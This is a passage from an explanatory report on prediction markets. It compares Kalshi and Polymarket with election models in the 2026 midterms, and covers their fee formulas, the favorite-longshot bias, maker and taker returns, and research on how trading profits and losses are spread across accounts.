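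Morris reports that FiftyPlusOne's forecast for each chamber beat Kalshi's on all 95 days from 1 August. Its Senate forecast also beat Polymarket's on all 95 days, and its House forecast did so on 93. As in 2024, all the daily wins in each chamber depend on a single outcome.

Morris adds that anyone who had bet on the model's forecasts would have made money. From late May, FiftyPlusOne gave Democrats an average 57% chance of winning the Senate, while Kalshi's price averaged 51 cents, so a trader who trusted the model would have expected to gain an average of 6 cents per contract before fees. The actual gain was 49 cents, most of which was luck. Someone who bought the same contracts out of party loyalty would have gained the same amount.

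### Forecasts of individual seats

Forecasts for the 435 House seats and 35 Senate seats provide more evidence of a forecaster's skill than forecasts of which party will control each chamber. They show whether the forecaster can tell which seats a party is likely to win, as well as whether the party will have a good year.

Even so, the 470 seats provide far fewer than 470 separate tests. Suppose there are 40 close seats, and one forecaster gives Democrats a 50% chance in each while another gives them 58%. If Democrats win 28 of the 40, the second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.22 against 0.25. If Republicans win 28, the second forecaster has the worse score, 0.29 against 0.25. In both cases, the difference comes entirely from one judgment about the national mood, which the second forecaster applied to all 40 seats.

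Morris found that FiftyPlusOne's race-by-race Senate forecasts were more accurate than Kalshi's on 94 of the 95 days and more accurate than Polymarket's on 92. For the House, the markets were slightly more accurate for much of the summer, but FiftyPlusOne overtook them in the fall. Morris ranked FiftyPlusOne second overall across six measures of accuracy, behind Silver Bulletin and ahead of both markets.

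In a more independent comparison published on 6 November, The New York Times found that prediction markets "performed no better than election forecasts" for most of the race (quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?*, 2026). The markets did better as Election Day approached, which the Times attributed to forecasts and polls becoming stale.

Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, adds that the Times scored only individual races and that FiftyPlusOne had the best record over the whole cycle. FiftyPlusOne sells its forecasts to campaigns and financial firms, so it has a commercial reason to publicize the result, but the account is more believable because Morris accepts that the markets were ahead in the final days.

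The two analyses don't fully agree on when the markets did well. Morris reports that they did relatively well on House seats in the summer and fell behind in the fall, while the Times reports that they improved toward the end. The analyses may have scored different sets of races or used different prices for thinly traded contracts, and the gaps in accuracy may have been small enough for such choices to change the ranking. The Times is the better guide on timing because, unlike Morris, it wasn't grading its own model.

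Its finding also matches earlier evidence. Iowa's prices did worst against adjusted polls early in the campaign, and in the intelligence tournament, traders' stated beliefs were more accurate than the market price only in the first half of the time a question was open. Morris argues that the early months matter most because that is when campaigns and investors decide where to put their money. The 2026 record gives no reason to prefer a market price to a good model for those decisions.

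Choosing a good model in advance is harder. FiftyPlusOne had no record of its own in August. A reader who picked The Economist instead would have done worse than the markets on control of either chamber. Silver Bulletin was a safer choice because Nate Silver had a long record, though its 2024 forecast had scored worse than every market.

Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, concluded that the markets largely beat late polls at identifying the winners of several key races. This fits the Times's finding about the final days, but raw polls are easier to beat than models, as the Iowa comparisons showed. The races were also too few to support a strong conclusion.

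### Polymarket's 98% accuracy rate

Three weeks before the midterms, a Polymarket spokesperson said the company's election markets were 98% accurate one day before an election (Lang and Price, 2026, *Inside the booming market for US midterm election bets*). After the midterms, a person familiar with the matter gave Reuters about the same figure for those races.

A rate like this can sound more impressive than it is, because most seats in Congress are safe for one party. Suppose 400 of the 470 seats are safe and 70 are competitive. Someone who knew which party held each safe seat and tossed a coin for the rest would call about 93% of the seats correctly. To reach 98%, they would need to call about 61 of the 70 competitive seats correctly, which is good but still means nine wrong calls in the races people care about.

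The rate could also include contracts on questions other than who wins. Lang and Price report that only 16% of the 2026 congressional markets were about the winner, compared with 71% in 2024, while 58% were about the winning margin. As in 2024, contracts on narrow ranges of the margin would add many easy successes to a count of right and wrong calls. A Brier score for the competitive seats alone would be much more informative.

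Prediction markets had a notable miss in South Carolina, where the Democrat Annie Andrews beat the Republican Darline Graham in one of the Senate races that had attracted the most betting. One upset doesn't show that a price was wrong. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on other unexpected results that year, in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin. These are selected failures, and a fair record would include every election that the exchanges listed.

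### Why a market may add little to the models

Market prices didn't beat the models all year, which may seem odd because traders can read every published forecast for free. They could at least copy the best model and then improve on it.

Nobody knows in advance which model is best, so a sensible trader might start from an average of them. The six models in Morris's comparison gave Democrats an average 92% chance of winning the House, and the two markets finished at 94% and 94.5%. Traders may have reached those prices in other ways, but averaging the published models would have come within 2.5 percentage points of both. An average avoids relying on the worst model alone, but it will usually be less accurate than whichever model turns out to be best.

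To improve on that average, a trader needs information the models lack and a reason to pay for it. In 2024 the French trader Théo could afford a private poll because he had bet tens of millions of dollars on the presidential race. Few congressional contracts offer stakes close to that. By 10 August 2026 traders had bet on 460 of the 470 seats, according to *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), a briefing from the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a Washington research group that is critical of election betting. But the group found that 87% of the markets it examined held less than $10,000. A proper poll of a House district can easily cost more than anyone could win in such a market.

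Most of the money was in a few Senate races, especially the one in Texas. US election markets made up only 3.4% of Polymarket's trading in the final month, compared with 77% in 2024, according to *The midterms are 3% of Polymarket*, an analysis by TickFoundry, a company that sells trading data.

Copying also makes a price less useful as a check on the polls. In September the polls pointed to a very good year for Democrats. Yglesias (2026) looked at the markets in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?* to see whether pollsters might be reaching too many Democrats. Prices were slightly less favorable to Democrats than Nate Silver's model but broadly agreed with the polls. Yglesias found this a useful "gut check" but noted that the markets didn't seem to add much to polling.

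The agreement between market prices and polls is reassuring only if traders also used evidence besides the polls. If the polls overstate Democratic support by four points and traders set their prices mainly from those polls, the two will agree but both will be wrong. Traders who suspect such an error can bet against it, but without better data they are guessing.

Markets have a clearer advantage over models in the last few days before the vote. Models get little new data after the final polls, while traders can react within minutes to early-voting figures or a late scandal. Traders can also see and combine every model's final forecast. This could explain the late improvement that the Times found, even if traders had no private information.

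The wait for payout, which pulls prices toward 50 cents, may have contributed to the markets' weaker forecasts earlier in the year. From late May to Election Day, Democrats' average chance of winning the House was 89% on FiftyPlusOne, 87% on Polymarket and 84% on Kalshi. The wait can't explain the Senate gap, because prices there were already near 50 cents.

A small group did most of the trading, at least on Polymarket, although a Kalshi spokesperson described the markets' data to Lang and Price as "bottom-up, not elites-driven". The top 1% of Polymarket wallets by volume accounted for 70% of congressional trading up to 30 September, and ten wallets accounted for 17% in August. A few active traders can keep a price accurate, as they seem to have done in Iowa, but their price is a poor guide to what the wider public thinks.

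### Who made money on the midterms

More than half of the Polymarket accounts that bet on the midterms lost money, according to a November brief from the Anti-Corruption Data Collective. The top 1% of accounts took 91% of the profits, as reported in CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*, which gives a total of roughly $23 million. That total could be all the profits or only the top 1%'s share, but either way the other winning accounts made a little over $2 million combined.

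The collective's research uses data that the exchanges disclose, including Polymarket's public record of trades by wallet. One person can hold several wallets, so someone who lost money in one may have gained more in another.

The losing accounts together must have lost about as much as the winners made, plus any fees. The share of accounts that lost money doesn't show how much a typical one lost, since a $5 loss and a $5,000 loss each count as one account. That share also depends on what people bought. Even at a fair price, nine out of ten people who each buy one 10-cent contract, all on unrelated events, will lose their stake. The result is broadly similar to Kalshi's in 2024, when 42% of election traders made some profit.

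The top 1%'s large share of the profits could arise without any skill. Suppose 1,000 people bet on a coin toss, half on each side, at a fair price of 50 cents. On each side, ten people bet $10,000 each and 490 bet $50 each. The ten large winners make a total of $100,000, and the 490 small winners make a total of $24,500. The top 1% of accounts has taken 80% of the profits by betting more.

Unequal stakes could therefore account for much of the 91%, and ranking accounts by profit after the event also favors traders who were lucky. To separate skill from luck, researchers need to follow the same accounts over many unrelated bets. The midterms are a poor test because a trader who backed Democrats everywhere could win dozens of bets from a single correct opinion.

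In its October statement to Lang and Price, before the loss figures appeared, Polymarket discussed the accuracy of its forecasts and its systems for detecting misconduct. Neither is much help in judging a trader's chance of making money. On the eve of the election, someone who bought a Democratic House contract on Polymarket at 94.5 cents gained 5.5 cents before costs, while someone who took the other side at about the same price lost the whole stake. At 94.5 cents, a trader had to be right about 17 times to make up for being wrong once.

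## Kalshi's contracts: fees, cheap bets and who posts the price

The gains and losses on midterm contracts in the last example were before costs. The standard formula for a taker's fee, which Kalshi has filed with its regulator, is:

fee = 0.07 × C × P × (1 − P)

C is the number of contracts and P is the price in dollars. A buyer at 10 cents would gain 90 cents by winning, and the price implies a 10% chance of that. Kalshi multiplies the 90 cents by 10% to get 9 cents, which it calls the expected earnings, and charges 7% of that, or 0.63 cents. Expected earnings in this sense differ from expected profit, which is zero at a fair price.

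In cents, the fee is highest at a price of 50 cents and is the same at 10 cents as at 90. As a share of the stake, it is 7% × (1 − P), so it is highest on cheap contracts. The table shows the cost of buying 100 contracts. The last column assumes that the buyer immediately sells them to someone bidding 2 cents less per contract.

| Price | Stake | Fee to buy | Fee as share of stake | Total cost of buying and reselling |
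|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $10 | $0.63 | 6.3% | $3.15 (31.5% of stake) |
| 50 cents | $50 | $1.75 | 3.5% | $5.50 (11% of stake) |
| 90 cents | $90 | $0.63 | 0.7% | $3.37 (3.7% of stake) |

Someone who sells early pays the spread and a second fee. Holding until payout avoids the second fee because Kalshi doesn't charge for settlement. If the true chance in the 50-cent example is 49%, midway between the bid and the ask, holding costs an average of $2.75, half as much as reselling at once. A buyer who holds still needs to win 51.75% of the time to break even.

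Fees can take a larger share of the stake on very small orders. Kalshi's *Fee Rounding* explains that some accounts hold balances in whole cents, so a single 10-cent contract costs 11 cents, a fee of 10% of the stake. Brokers can also charge more than the exchange. Sleeper's *Fee Disclosure* (2025) lists a flat 2 cents per contract for trading on Kalshi, half for the broker and half for the exchange. On a 5-cent contract that is 40% of the stake, compared with less than 7% under Kalshi's own formula.

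### Fees on the two exchanges

Polymarket uses the same formula but varies the 0.07 by subject. It charged no fees until 2026, when it introduced them for crypto markets in January, sports in February and most other subjects in March, according to Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*. The table shows the taker fee on 100 contracts. The Polymarket rates shown applied until 20 November 2026, when the company was due to change its fees.

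| Exchange and subject | At 10 or 90 cents | At 50 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, standard rate | $0.63 | $1.75 |
| Polymarket, crypto | $0.63 | $1.75 |
| Polymarket, sports, economics, culture and weather | $0.45 | $1.25 |
| Polymarket, politics, finance and technology | $0.36 | $1.00 |
| Polymarket, geopolitics | $0 | $0 |

The *Trading Fee Schedule* for Polymarket's separate US exchange set the taker fee at 0.1% of the purchase price. River Markets, a trading-services company, describes a later schedule in which the fee depends on the market's subject.

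Makers pay no fees on Polymarket's main exchange, and some get a rebate. Under Polymarket's newer rules, a maker must trade at least $200,000 in 30 days to get a standard rebate, which would exclude most ordinary users.

Kalshi began charging some makers after April 2025. Its first maker fee was a flat 0.25 cents per contract, which the gambling news site InGame pointed out was a quarter of the stake on a 1-cent contract. Kalshi then switched maker fees to the taker formula, with 0.0175 in place of 0.07, so a maker who pays a fee now pays a quarter of what a taker does. In River Markets' case study of a 50,000-contract order, the fee was $598 for a taker and $155 for a maker.

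River Markets describes the maker fee as covering every subject, but Kalshi's help page, *Fees*, mentions it only for some markets. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers* that Kalshi also started charging makers on parlays in August 2026. Special events can have their own rates, so the safest guide is the fee on the order screen, behind the information icon next to "You're buying".

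The spread can cost as much as the fee, although fee schedules don't include it. Qin and Yang estimated that takers on Polymarket traded about 1.6 cents from the midpoint between the bid and the ask in the median sports market, 1.5 cents in the median politics market and 0.7 cents in the median crypto market. A taker buying a sports contract at 50 cents would therefore pay about 1.6 cents for the spread and 1.25 cents in fees.

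### Cheap contracts on Kalshi

Traders can lose far more from overpaying for a contract than from fees. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) compares prices with outcomes for 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. It leaves out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading and markets that opened and closed within a day, such as hourly bets on crypto prices.

For each contract they recorded the last price before trading closed and, where they could, the price at the same time on each of the ten days before. This gave them 156,986 trades, each with a YES buyer and a NO buyer, so they had 313,972 prices to compare with outcomes. About two-thirds of these prices were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents.

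The prices were useful to readers. Contracts with higher prices won more often, and the average error shrank each day as the close approached. But cheap contracts won slightly less often than their prices implied, and expensive ones slightly more often. The straight line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to the data implies that a YES contract at 10 cents was about 1.4 cents too expensive and one at 90 cents was about 1.3 cents too cheap. Errors of that size matter little to a reader.

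For a trader, a pricing error of a cent or two on a 5-cent contract is a large part of the stake. Suppose someone buys 100 different contracts at 5 cents each and three of them win. The buyer spends $5 and gets back $3, a loss of 40%. The people on the other side pay 95 cents for each contract and win 97 times, so they spend $95 and get back $97, a gain of about 2%.

The favorite–longshot bias is the pattern in which bets on unlikely outcomes return less per dollar than bets on likely ones. Economists have documented it in horse racing for decades. On Kalshi, people who bought contracts at 10 cents or less lost more than 60% on average, after fees. Contracts priced above 50 cents had slightly positive average returns.

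### How the average contract can lose 20%

Bürgi and colleagues found that the average contract lost about 20% before fees. This seems impossible, because before fees every dollar that one trader loses goes to another. The explanation is that they averaged the returns on contracts, counting each contract once regardless of its price. The 5-cent example shows how the two calculations differ:

| | Stake | Payout | Return |
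|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers at 5 cents | $5 | $3 | −40% |
| Buyers at 95 cents | $95 | $97 | +2.1% |
| Average of the two returns | | | −19% |
| All the money together | $100 | $100 | 0% |

The −20% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the share of their money that people lost on Kalshi. It is the return for someone who buys equal dollar amounts of every contract. Few people do that, and anyone who puts most of their money into expensive contracts would do much better.

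Parlays show how far the number of contracts can differ from the money staked on them. *Kalshi's $3bn Saturday* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that on one Saturday in September 2026, long-shot parlays made up 38% of Kalshi's record $3.01 billion volume but only $4.1 million of stakes. If that volume counts each contract at its $1 payout, the average long-shot parlay contract cost less than half a cent.

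### Makers and takers

Kalshi records who posted each offer (the maker) and who accepted it (the taker), so Bürgi and colleagues could calculate returns for both. The average return was −9.64% for makers and −31.46% for takers, after the taker fee. These are again averages across contracts, so they don't mean the typical taker lost 31% of their money.

The 22-point gap between makers and takers is partly due to takers buying more of the worst contracts. Those priced at 10 cents or less made up 38% of takers' purchases and 29% of makers'. If those contracts lost 60% for everyone, this difference would account for about 5 points of the gap. Fees are never more than 7% of the stake, so they can account for less than 7 points. Most of the rest must come from takers paying more for similar contracts.

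A one-cent difference in price affects returns much more on cheap contracts than on expensive ones. If a contract wins 3% of the time, a taker who pays 5 cents loses 40% on average, while a maker who waits and gets it for 4 cents loses 25%. Saving a cent on a 95-cent contract improves the return by only about one percentage point.

Makers did better, but the bias affected their returns too. They lost money on average when they bought cheap contracts and made an average profit, of 2.6%, only on contracts at 50 cents or more. Takers' losses shrank as prices rose, but the average taker would still have lost money buying favorites.

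Takers also overpay for YES contracts in particular. Becker (2026) found this by dividing gains and losses on Kalshi by role (maker or taker) and side (YES or NO), and *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) builds on that work. A 5-cent contract can be YES on an unlikely event or NO on an almost certain one. If people only misjudged small chances, the two would be equally bad purchases. An extra loss on YES suggests that people also like betting that something will happen.

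The results from Bürgi and colleagues fit this in one type of market, where only one of several possible outcomes can happen, such as who wins an Oscar. Their fitted line for these markets shows YES buyers losing nearly a cent per contract even at 50 cents, while the loss at that price across all markets is close to zero. Most contracts in the one-winner markets were cheap, though, so the line is only a rough guide near 50 cents.

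### Disagreement and overstated small chances

Bürgi and colleagues built a model to explain why makers and takers both lose on cheap contracts, and why takers lose more. In the model, traders disagree about an event's probability. Each trader either accepts an existing offer, which guarantees a trade, or posts a new one, which may go unfilled, depending on which they think will be more profitable.

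The April 2025 inflation contract has a best bid of 28 cents and a best ask of 32. Buying at 32 cents costs 33.5 cents with the fee. Suppose a trader who instead bids 28 cents has a 60% chance of finding a seller.

| Trader's belief | Expected gain from taking | Expected gain from posting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 35 − 33.5 = 1.5 cents | 0.6 × (35 − 28) = 4.2 cents | Post |
| 50% | 50 − 33.5 = 16.5 cents | 0.6 × (50 − 28) = 13.2 cents | Take |

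Someone who puts the chance at about 42% would do equally well with either choice. Anyone more confident than that accepts the offer. Takers therefore have the most extreme opinions, which are more often wrong, so they tend to overpay.

Disagreement alone would produce a different pattern from the one on Kalshi. Makers would profit at every price by trading with overconfident takers, and they would do best on cheap contracts, where they actually lost money. So the model also assumes that the average trader's belief is slightly too close to 50%:

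average belief = true chance + 0.09 × (50% − true chance)

Under this rule, people overestimate a 40% chance only slightly, at 41%, but they put a 5% chance at 9%, nearly double. With this small bias added, the model's average returns are close to the actual ones for both makers and takers.

The model's good fit is not strong evidence that it is right, because the researchers chose its three main settings to match the same 20 average returns it explains. Many combinations of disagreement and matching rates fit about equally well, although the bias toward 50% stayed between 0.06 and 0.12 in the best ones. The model is also least realistic for unlikely events, where the bias matters most. Traders' opinions in the model have a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points around the average, so about a fifth of traders would give a 5% event a probability below zero. Bürgi and colleagues reply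 that these traders would act like anyone else with a strong opinion.

People might also buy cheap contracts for enjoyment. Someone might know that a 5-cent contract wins only 3% of the time and still buy it for the chance to turn $5 into $100. The model assumes every purchase is an attempt to profit, so it can't distinguish this person from one who has misjudged the odds.

The wait for payout can't explain much of the bias on Kalshi, because it matters mainly when a contract has months to run, and all of the prices came from the last ten days of trading. Thin trading isn't a good explanation either. When Bürgi and colleagues divided the contracts into five groups by volume, the bias appeared in all five, though it was strongest in the group with the least trading.

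### Why other traders don't remove the bias

If favorites are too cheap, traders could profit by buying them until the bias disappears. Bürgi and colleagues suggest the markets are too small to attract many professionals. Even in the most heavily traded tenth of contracts, average volume was only $526,245. A large buyer would also push the price up, reducing the potential profit.

Risk could be another reason. Makers earned an average profit of 2.6% on their more expensive contracts, with a standard deviation of 33%. A trader can reduce that risk by buying many unrelated contracts, so risk explains small traders' caution better than it explains the absence of large firms. Finally, few people may have known about the bias before the research came out.

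The bias seemed to be weakening already. The fitted bias was less than half as strong in the first four months of 2025 as in 2024. Since then, Kalshi's trading has grown greatly and shifted to sports, so the losses above may not describe the exchange today. Kalshi's maker fee, which takes up to 0.9% of the stake on a 50-cent contract, has also reduced the profit from posting offers.

Whelan advises traders to be "very wary" of cheap contracts and to remember that posting an offer is usually better value than accepting one. But a posted offer may go unfilled, and informed traders are most likely to accept it when the price is bad for the person who posted it. Posting offers therefore saves ordinary traders money only if they also monitor their open orders.

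### Testing the bias on Polymarket

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for the same bias in 588 million Polymarket trades made by 2.48 million wallets from November 2022 to March 2026. They compared the price of every purchase in a settled market with its payout, ignoring fees and assuming buyers held their contracts to the end. They counted purchases below 10 cents as longshots and those at 90 cents or more as favorites.

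The result for longshots depended on how the returns were averaged. Polymarket groups related markets into "events". The 2024 presidential election, for example, was one event with separate markets on Trump, Harris and other candidates.

| What counts equally | Return on longshots | 95% confidence interval | Return on favorites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar | −19.35% | −46.99% to +8.30% | +0.83% |
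| Each market | −6.30% | −8.38% to −4.22% | +0.28% |
| Each event | +4.09% | +1.29% to +6.90% | +0.39% |

Averaging by event instead of by market can turn a loss into a gain. Suppose one event has ten markets in which longshots lose 10%, and four other events have one market each in which longshots gain 10%. The average across the 14 markets is a loss of about 4%, but the average across the five events is a gain of 6%. Something similar happened on Polymarket, where longshots did worse in events with many markets. The largest event had 144 markets, while at least half of all events had just one.

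The dollar figure is the most negative because people spent more on longshots in events where longshots did badly. It is also the least certain, and its interval includes a gain. A winning longshot pays more than ten times the stake, so a few popular winners could change the total substantially.

Longshots made up 18% of purchases but only 1.2% of the money, or $273.6 million. A 19.35% loss on that amount is about $53 million over more than three years. The dollar figure best describes how buyers did as a group. The event figure describes the result for someone who chose events at random and spent the same amount on longshots in each. Neither figure predicts the result of a particular contract.

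Both Polymarket losses are much smaller than the loss of more than 60% on Kalshi. Part of the difference probably comes from how the studies counted purchases. Bürgi and colleagues weighted 1-cent and 10-cent prices equally, and many of their prices came from the last trade before closing, when a 1-cent contract has almost no chance left. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted purchases within each market by the money spent, so the cheapest contracts had less influence.

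The percentage loss on cheap contracts depends heavily on how trades are weighted. Qin and Yang counted each Polymarket trade once and found that contracts under 10 cents lost an average of 0.23 cents each, about 4% of their average price of 5.2 cents. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe pooled all purchases and found the same loss per contract, but they counted every contract in each trade. Because people buy the cheapest contracts in large numbers, the average price was only about 1.2 cents, so the loss was 19% of the money spent.

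Favorites earned a small profit before fees, whether the researchers averaged returns per dollar (0.83%) or per market (0.28%), but costs could easily remove it. On a 95-cent contract, Polymarket's fee for politics would take about 0.2% of the stake, and Kalshi's standard fee would take about 0.35%, which is more than the entire per-market gain.

### The sports exception

The bias varied widely from one subject to another. The table shows returns on longshots.

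| Subject | Each market equal | Each dollar equal |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | −16.3% | −46.2% |
| Crypto | −14.8% | −12.6% |
| Culture | −26.5% | −18.8% |
| Technology | −20.7% | −18.9% |
| Finance | −2.6% | −72.4% |
| Weather | −25.2% | +24.7% |
| Sports | +2.4% | +18.1% |

Politics and crypto had the clearest bias, with statistically significant losses on longshots and gains on favorites under both methods. In sports, longshots made money on average under both methods, but neither gain was statistically significant. The interval for the dollar figure runs from a 75% loss to a 111% gain. There is no good evidence that Polymarket's sports markets have a longshot bias or that buying longshots in them is profitable.

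This exception matters because most trading on both exchanges is now on sports. Kalshi's cheap contracts lost 60% before May 2025, but sports had only just arrived on the exchange by then, so that figure may not apply to its sports longshots. The Polymarket result also doesn't show that parlays are good value, because a contract on an underdog winning a game is a different bet from a long-shot parlay.

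### Testing the explanations

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also checked whether the bias came from a lack of trading, in which case it should fade in busy markets. They divided longshot purchases into four groups by how much trading the market had already seen. Purchases in the busiest group lost 28.7 cents per dollar, while those in the other three lost between 4 and 7 cents.

That pattern fits a 2010 theory by Ottaviani and Sørensen. Suppose 80% of the money is on the favorite. That is stronger evidence for the favorite if the money comes from thousands of people who formed their opinions independently than if it comes from ten. But the odds depend only on how the money is divided, so as more people take part, favorites can win more often than their prices imply, and longshots less often.

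Accepting offers made the losses worse, as on Kalshi. When each market counted equally, takers lost 31.2% on longshots and makers lost 3.5%. The gap was much smaller per dollar, with takers losing 22.2% and makers 17.6%. Since makers lost money too, the cost of accepting a seller's price can't fully explain the losses.

Prices did not fall soon after someone accepted makers' offers, as would be expected if makers lose because they leave old offers open after bad news. Among longshot purchases that the researchers could follow throughout, the market price was 4.9% above the purchase price after five minutes and 6.6% above it after a day, but buyers who held to payout lost 36.3%. Some makers may still have lost money on old offers after bad news. The later prices may also be what other takers paid, so a maker could not necessarily have sold at them.

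Fees are also a poor explanation for the losses on longshots. They could make those losses worse by discouraging people from selling overpriced longshots, but longshots lost money even in markets without fees. They lost 5.2% there counting each market equally and 20.8% counting each dollar equally, although the 20.8% could be due to chance. In markets with fees, longshots lost 13% counting each market equally but gained 10% counting each dollar equally.

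Another theory is that longshots stay overpriced because correcting the price ties up too much cash. A trader who thinks all three candidates in a race are overpriced might want to sell YES contracts on each. Creating a YES and NO pair for each candidate takes $3. Because only one candidate can win, Polymarket lets traders in some events create all three YES contracts for $1 in total. If cash were the obstacle, longshots should be better value in those events. They were worse value, and buyers lost 25.8 cents per dollar, compared with 9.8 cents elsewhere. These were different events, so the comparison doesn't show that the cheaper arrangement caused the larger losses.

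Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found these losses among wallets at every level of experience. They then ranked wallets by how heavily they had bought longshots over the previous six months, given how much and what they traded. The top tenth made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases by value and lost 22.0% on them, while everyone else lost 20.3% on theirs.

Buyers who don't habitually buy longshots did almost as badly as those who do, so the losses don't come mainly from a small group of habitual buyers who choose especially badly. But these returns are calculated as if everyone held to payout, and an experienced trader may buy at 4 cents aiming to sell at 6. Whether experienced accounts make money overall also depends on their sales and other trades.

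## Polymarket's accounts: who wins and who loses

In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) calculated each Polymarket account's overall profit or loss from everything it bought, sold and held to payout. They used 588 million trades worth $67 billion, the same trades that Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe used to study longshots. About 69% of the 2.4 million accounts lost money between November 2022 and March 2026, according to Finance Magnates' *Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less Than Trading the Odds*. The top 1% of profitable accounts took 76.5% of the profits.

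That 1% is a share of only the accounts that made money. If 31% of the 2.4 million accounts were profitable, the top 1% of those profitable accounts is about 7,400 accounts, or 0.3% of the total. Articles such as Edelstein (2026), in *Study*, quote an earlier version of the paper, whose data end in October 2025 and whose percentages differ.

Within the top group, a few accounts made most of the money. Slashdot's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money, While Top 1% Claim 76.5% of Gains* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report on the same research, which found that 1,200 users made $591 million, more than half of all profits. Total profits were therefore less than $1.18 billion, so the 740,000 or so winners outside the top 1% made less than $380 each on average. Moneywise's *Two-thirds of all Polymarket profits go to just 0.1% of accounts* reports a similar result from a Wall Street Journal analysis.

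A few accounts can take most of the profits simply by staking most of the money, as the coin-toss example for the midterms showed. Finance Magnates reports that the top 1% of accounts supplied 72.8% of the money deposited in Polymarket's markets for a tournament in the video game Dota 2. If stakes are that unequal across the exchange, most of the concentration in profits could come from differences in bet size.

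### How much people lose

Most losing accounts lost only a few dollars. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, a Bloomberg News analysis by Silverman, Popper and Patino, covers the roughly two million Polymarket wallets active between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Almost half had won or lost less than $10. But more than 100,000 wallets, about 5%, had lost at least $1,000, almost twice as many as had made that much.

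They also separated out wallets that looked automated, counting a wallet as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it was active or made at least 1,000 trades in total. This follows a definition by Joshua Della Vedova, a finance professor at the University of San Diego. These wallets were about 5% of the total and did 75% of the trading, according to PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big*.

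The high-volume wallets made $131 million as a group, and all other wallets lost the same amount, about $69 per wallet on average. Most of the high-volume wallets also lost money, but the group came out ahead because of its biggest winners, including 823 wallets that each made more than $100,000. The $131 million is much smaller than the $591 million in the Washington Post report partly because it subtracts the group's losses, while the larger figure counts only winners.

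Some of these wallets may belong to people trading by hand, since 1,000 trades over 16 months is only about two a day. But the typical wallet in the group averaged 89 trades per active day, compared with 2.2 for the rest, so it is reasonable to guess that many are automated.

Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026) follows 11,989 accounts from 7 May to 19 June 2026. The typical account made 46 trades averaging $6.50 each. It spent a little over $600 and lost less than $2. Most accounts (58%) gained or lost less than $100.

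| Result over six weeks | All accounts | Accounts with at least 1,000 trades |
|---|---|---|
| Lost more than $1,000 | 9% | 33% |
| Finished within $1,000 of breaking even | 84% | 40% |
| Made more than $1,000 | 7% | 27% |
| Typical result | Lost less than $2 | Lost about $140 |

The highly active accounts made up 11% of the sample but roughly 40% of the accounts that lost more than $1,000, and about the same share of those that made more than $1,000. Their trades were no larger than other people's, at around $6 each, but they made far more of them, trading on 39 of the 42 days. A thousand $6 trades total $6,000, so a $140 loss is at most about 2% of the money traded.

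The typical user in Pew's sample is probably more active than the typical Polymarket account. Pew found its accounts through the 4,000 most recent trades on each of ten popular events, including a US–Iran ceasefire, the price of Bitcoin and the number of Elon Musk's tweets (Pew Research Center, *Appendix*, 2026). Someone who trades every day is much more likely to appear in those trades than someone who tried the site once. Pew also left out accounts that stopped trading before the six weeks began.

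About 56% of the accounts Pew studied lost money, compared with 69% of those studied by Akey and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is that costs add up over time while luck tends to even out. Someone who makes 100 even bets of $10 each, paying 30 cents in costs on each one, has about a 62% chance of finishing behind. After 1,000 such bets, the chance is about 82%.

### Wallets, open positions and volume

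The length of time covered can't explain every difference between these counts. The Motley Fool's *Do stocks beat prediction markets?* (2026) reports that more than 82% of Polymarket wallets lost money in 2025, a higher share than Akey and colleagues found over more than three years. The share depends partly on which wallets researchers include and how they treat unsettled contracts.

Akey and colleagues value open contracts at their market price, according to the description of their data in Grégoire's *Polymarket Users* (2026). Someone who bought a contract at 60 cents and still holds it at 50 cents therefore has a loss, even though the contract may later pay a dollar. Counting only settled contracts would leave out both losses and gains on open ones. Researchers can use the dataset to do either.

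One person can have several wallets, and several people may share one. Someone who makes opposite bets from two wallets can appear as one winner and one loser, despite breaking even overall. If large winners split their money among several wallets, profits are even more concentrated than the figures suggest. Envio, a blockchain data company, lists about 7.4 million Polymarket wallets but only 2.7 million accounts that have held a position, and neither figure is a count of people.

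Wash trading, which is rapidly buying and selling the same contract to create activity, makes the records harder to interpret. Traders sometimes do it in the hope of earning cryptocurrency rewards. Columbia University researchers estimated that wash trading made up an average of 25% of trading on Polymarket over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025). Akey and colleagues looked for wash trading but did not remove it from their main profit figures.

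Silverman and colleagues think wash trading is unlikely to affect figures on profits and losses, because wash traders don't hold positions for long. That is probably right for the total amounts of money, but wash trading could still affect the share of accounts that lose. If one person wash trades through 100 wallets and each loses a few cents, that adds 100 losing accounts to the count.

Researchers also measure volume in different ways. Envio's total of $59.9 billion counts the cash traders paid, not the notional value of the contracts. Akey and colleagues report $67 billion, while a study by Gómez-Cram and colleagues reports $13.76 billion for 2023 to 2025. The first total includes the busy early months of 2026, but differences in counting may also explain part of the gap. Dividing one source's losses by another's volume can therefore give a very misleading loss rate.

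### How the winners trade

Akey and colleagues found that successful traders tended to be makers and unsuccessful ones tended to be takers. Suppose a contract has a best bid of 48 cents, a best ask of 50 cents and a 49.5% chance of paying out $1. A taker who buys it at 50 cents loses half a cent on average, while a maker whose bid for the same contract is filled at 48 cents gains 1.5 cents on average.

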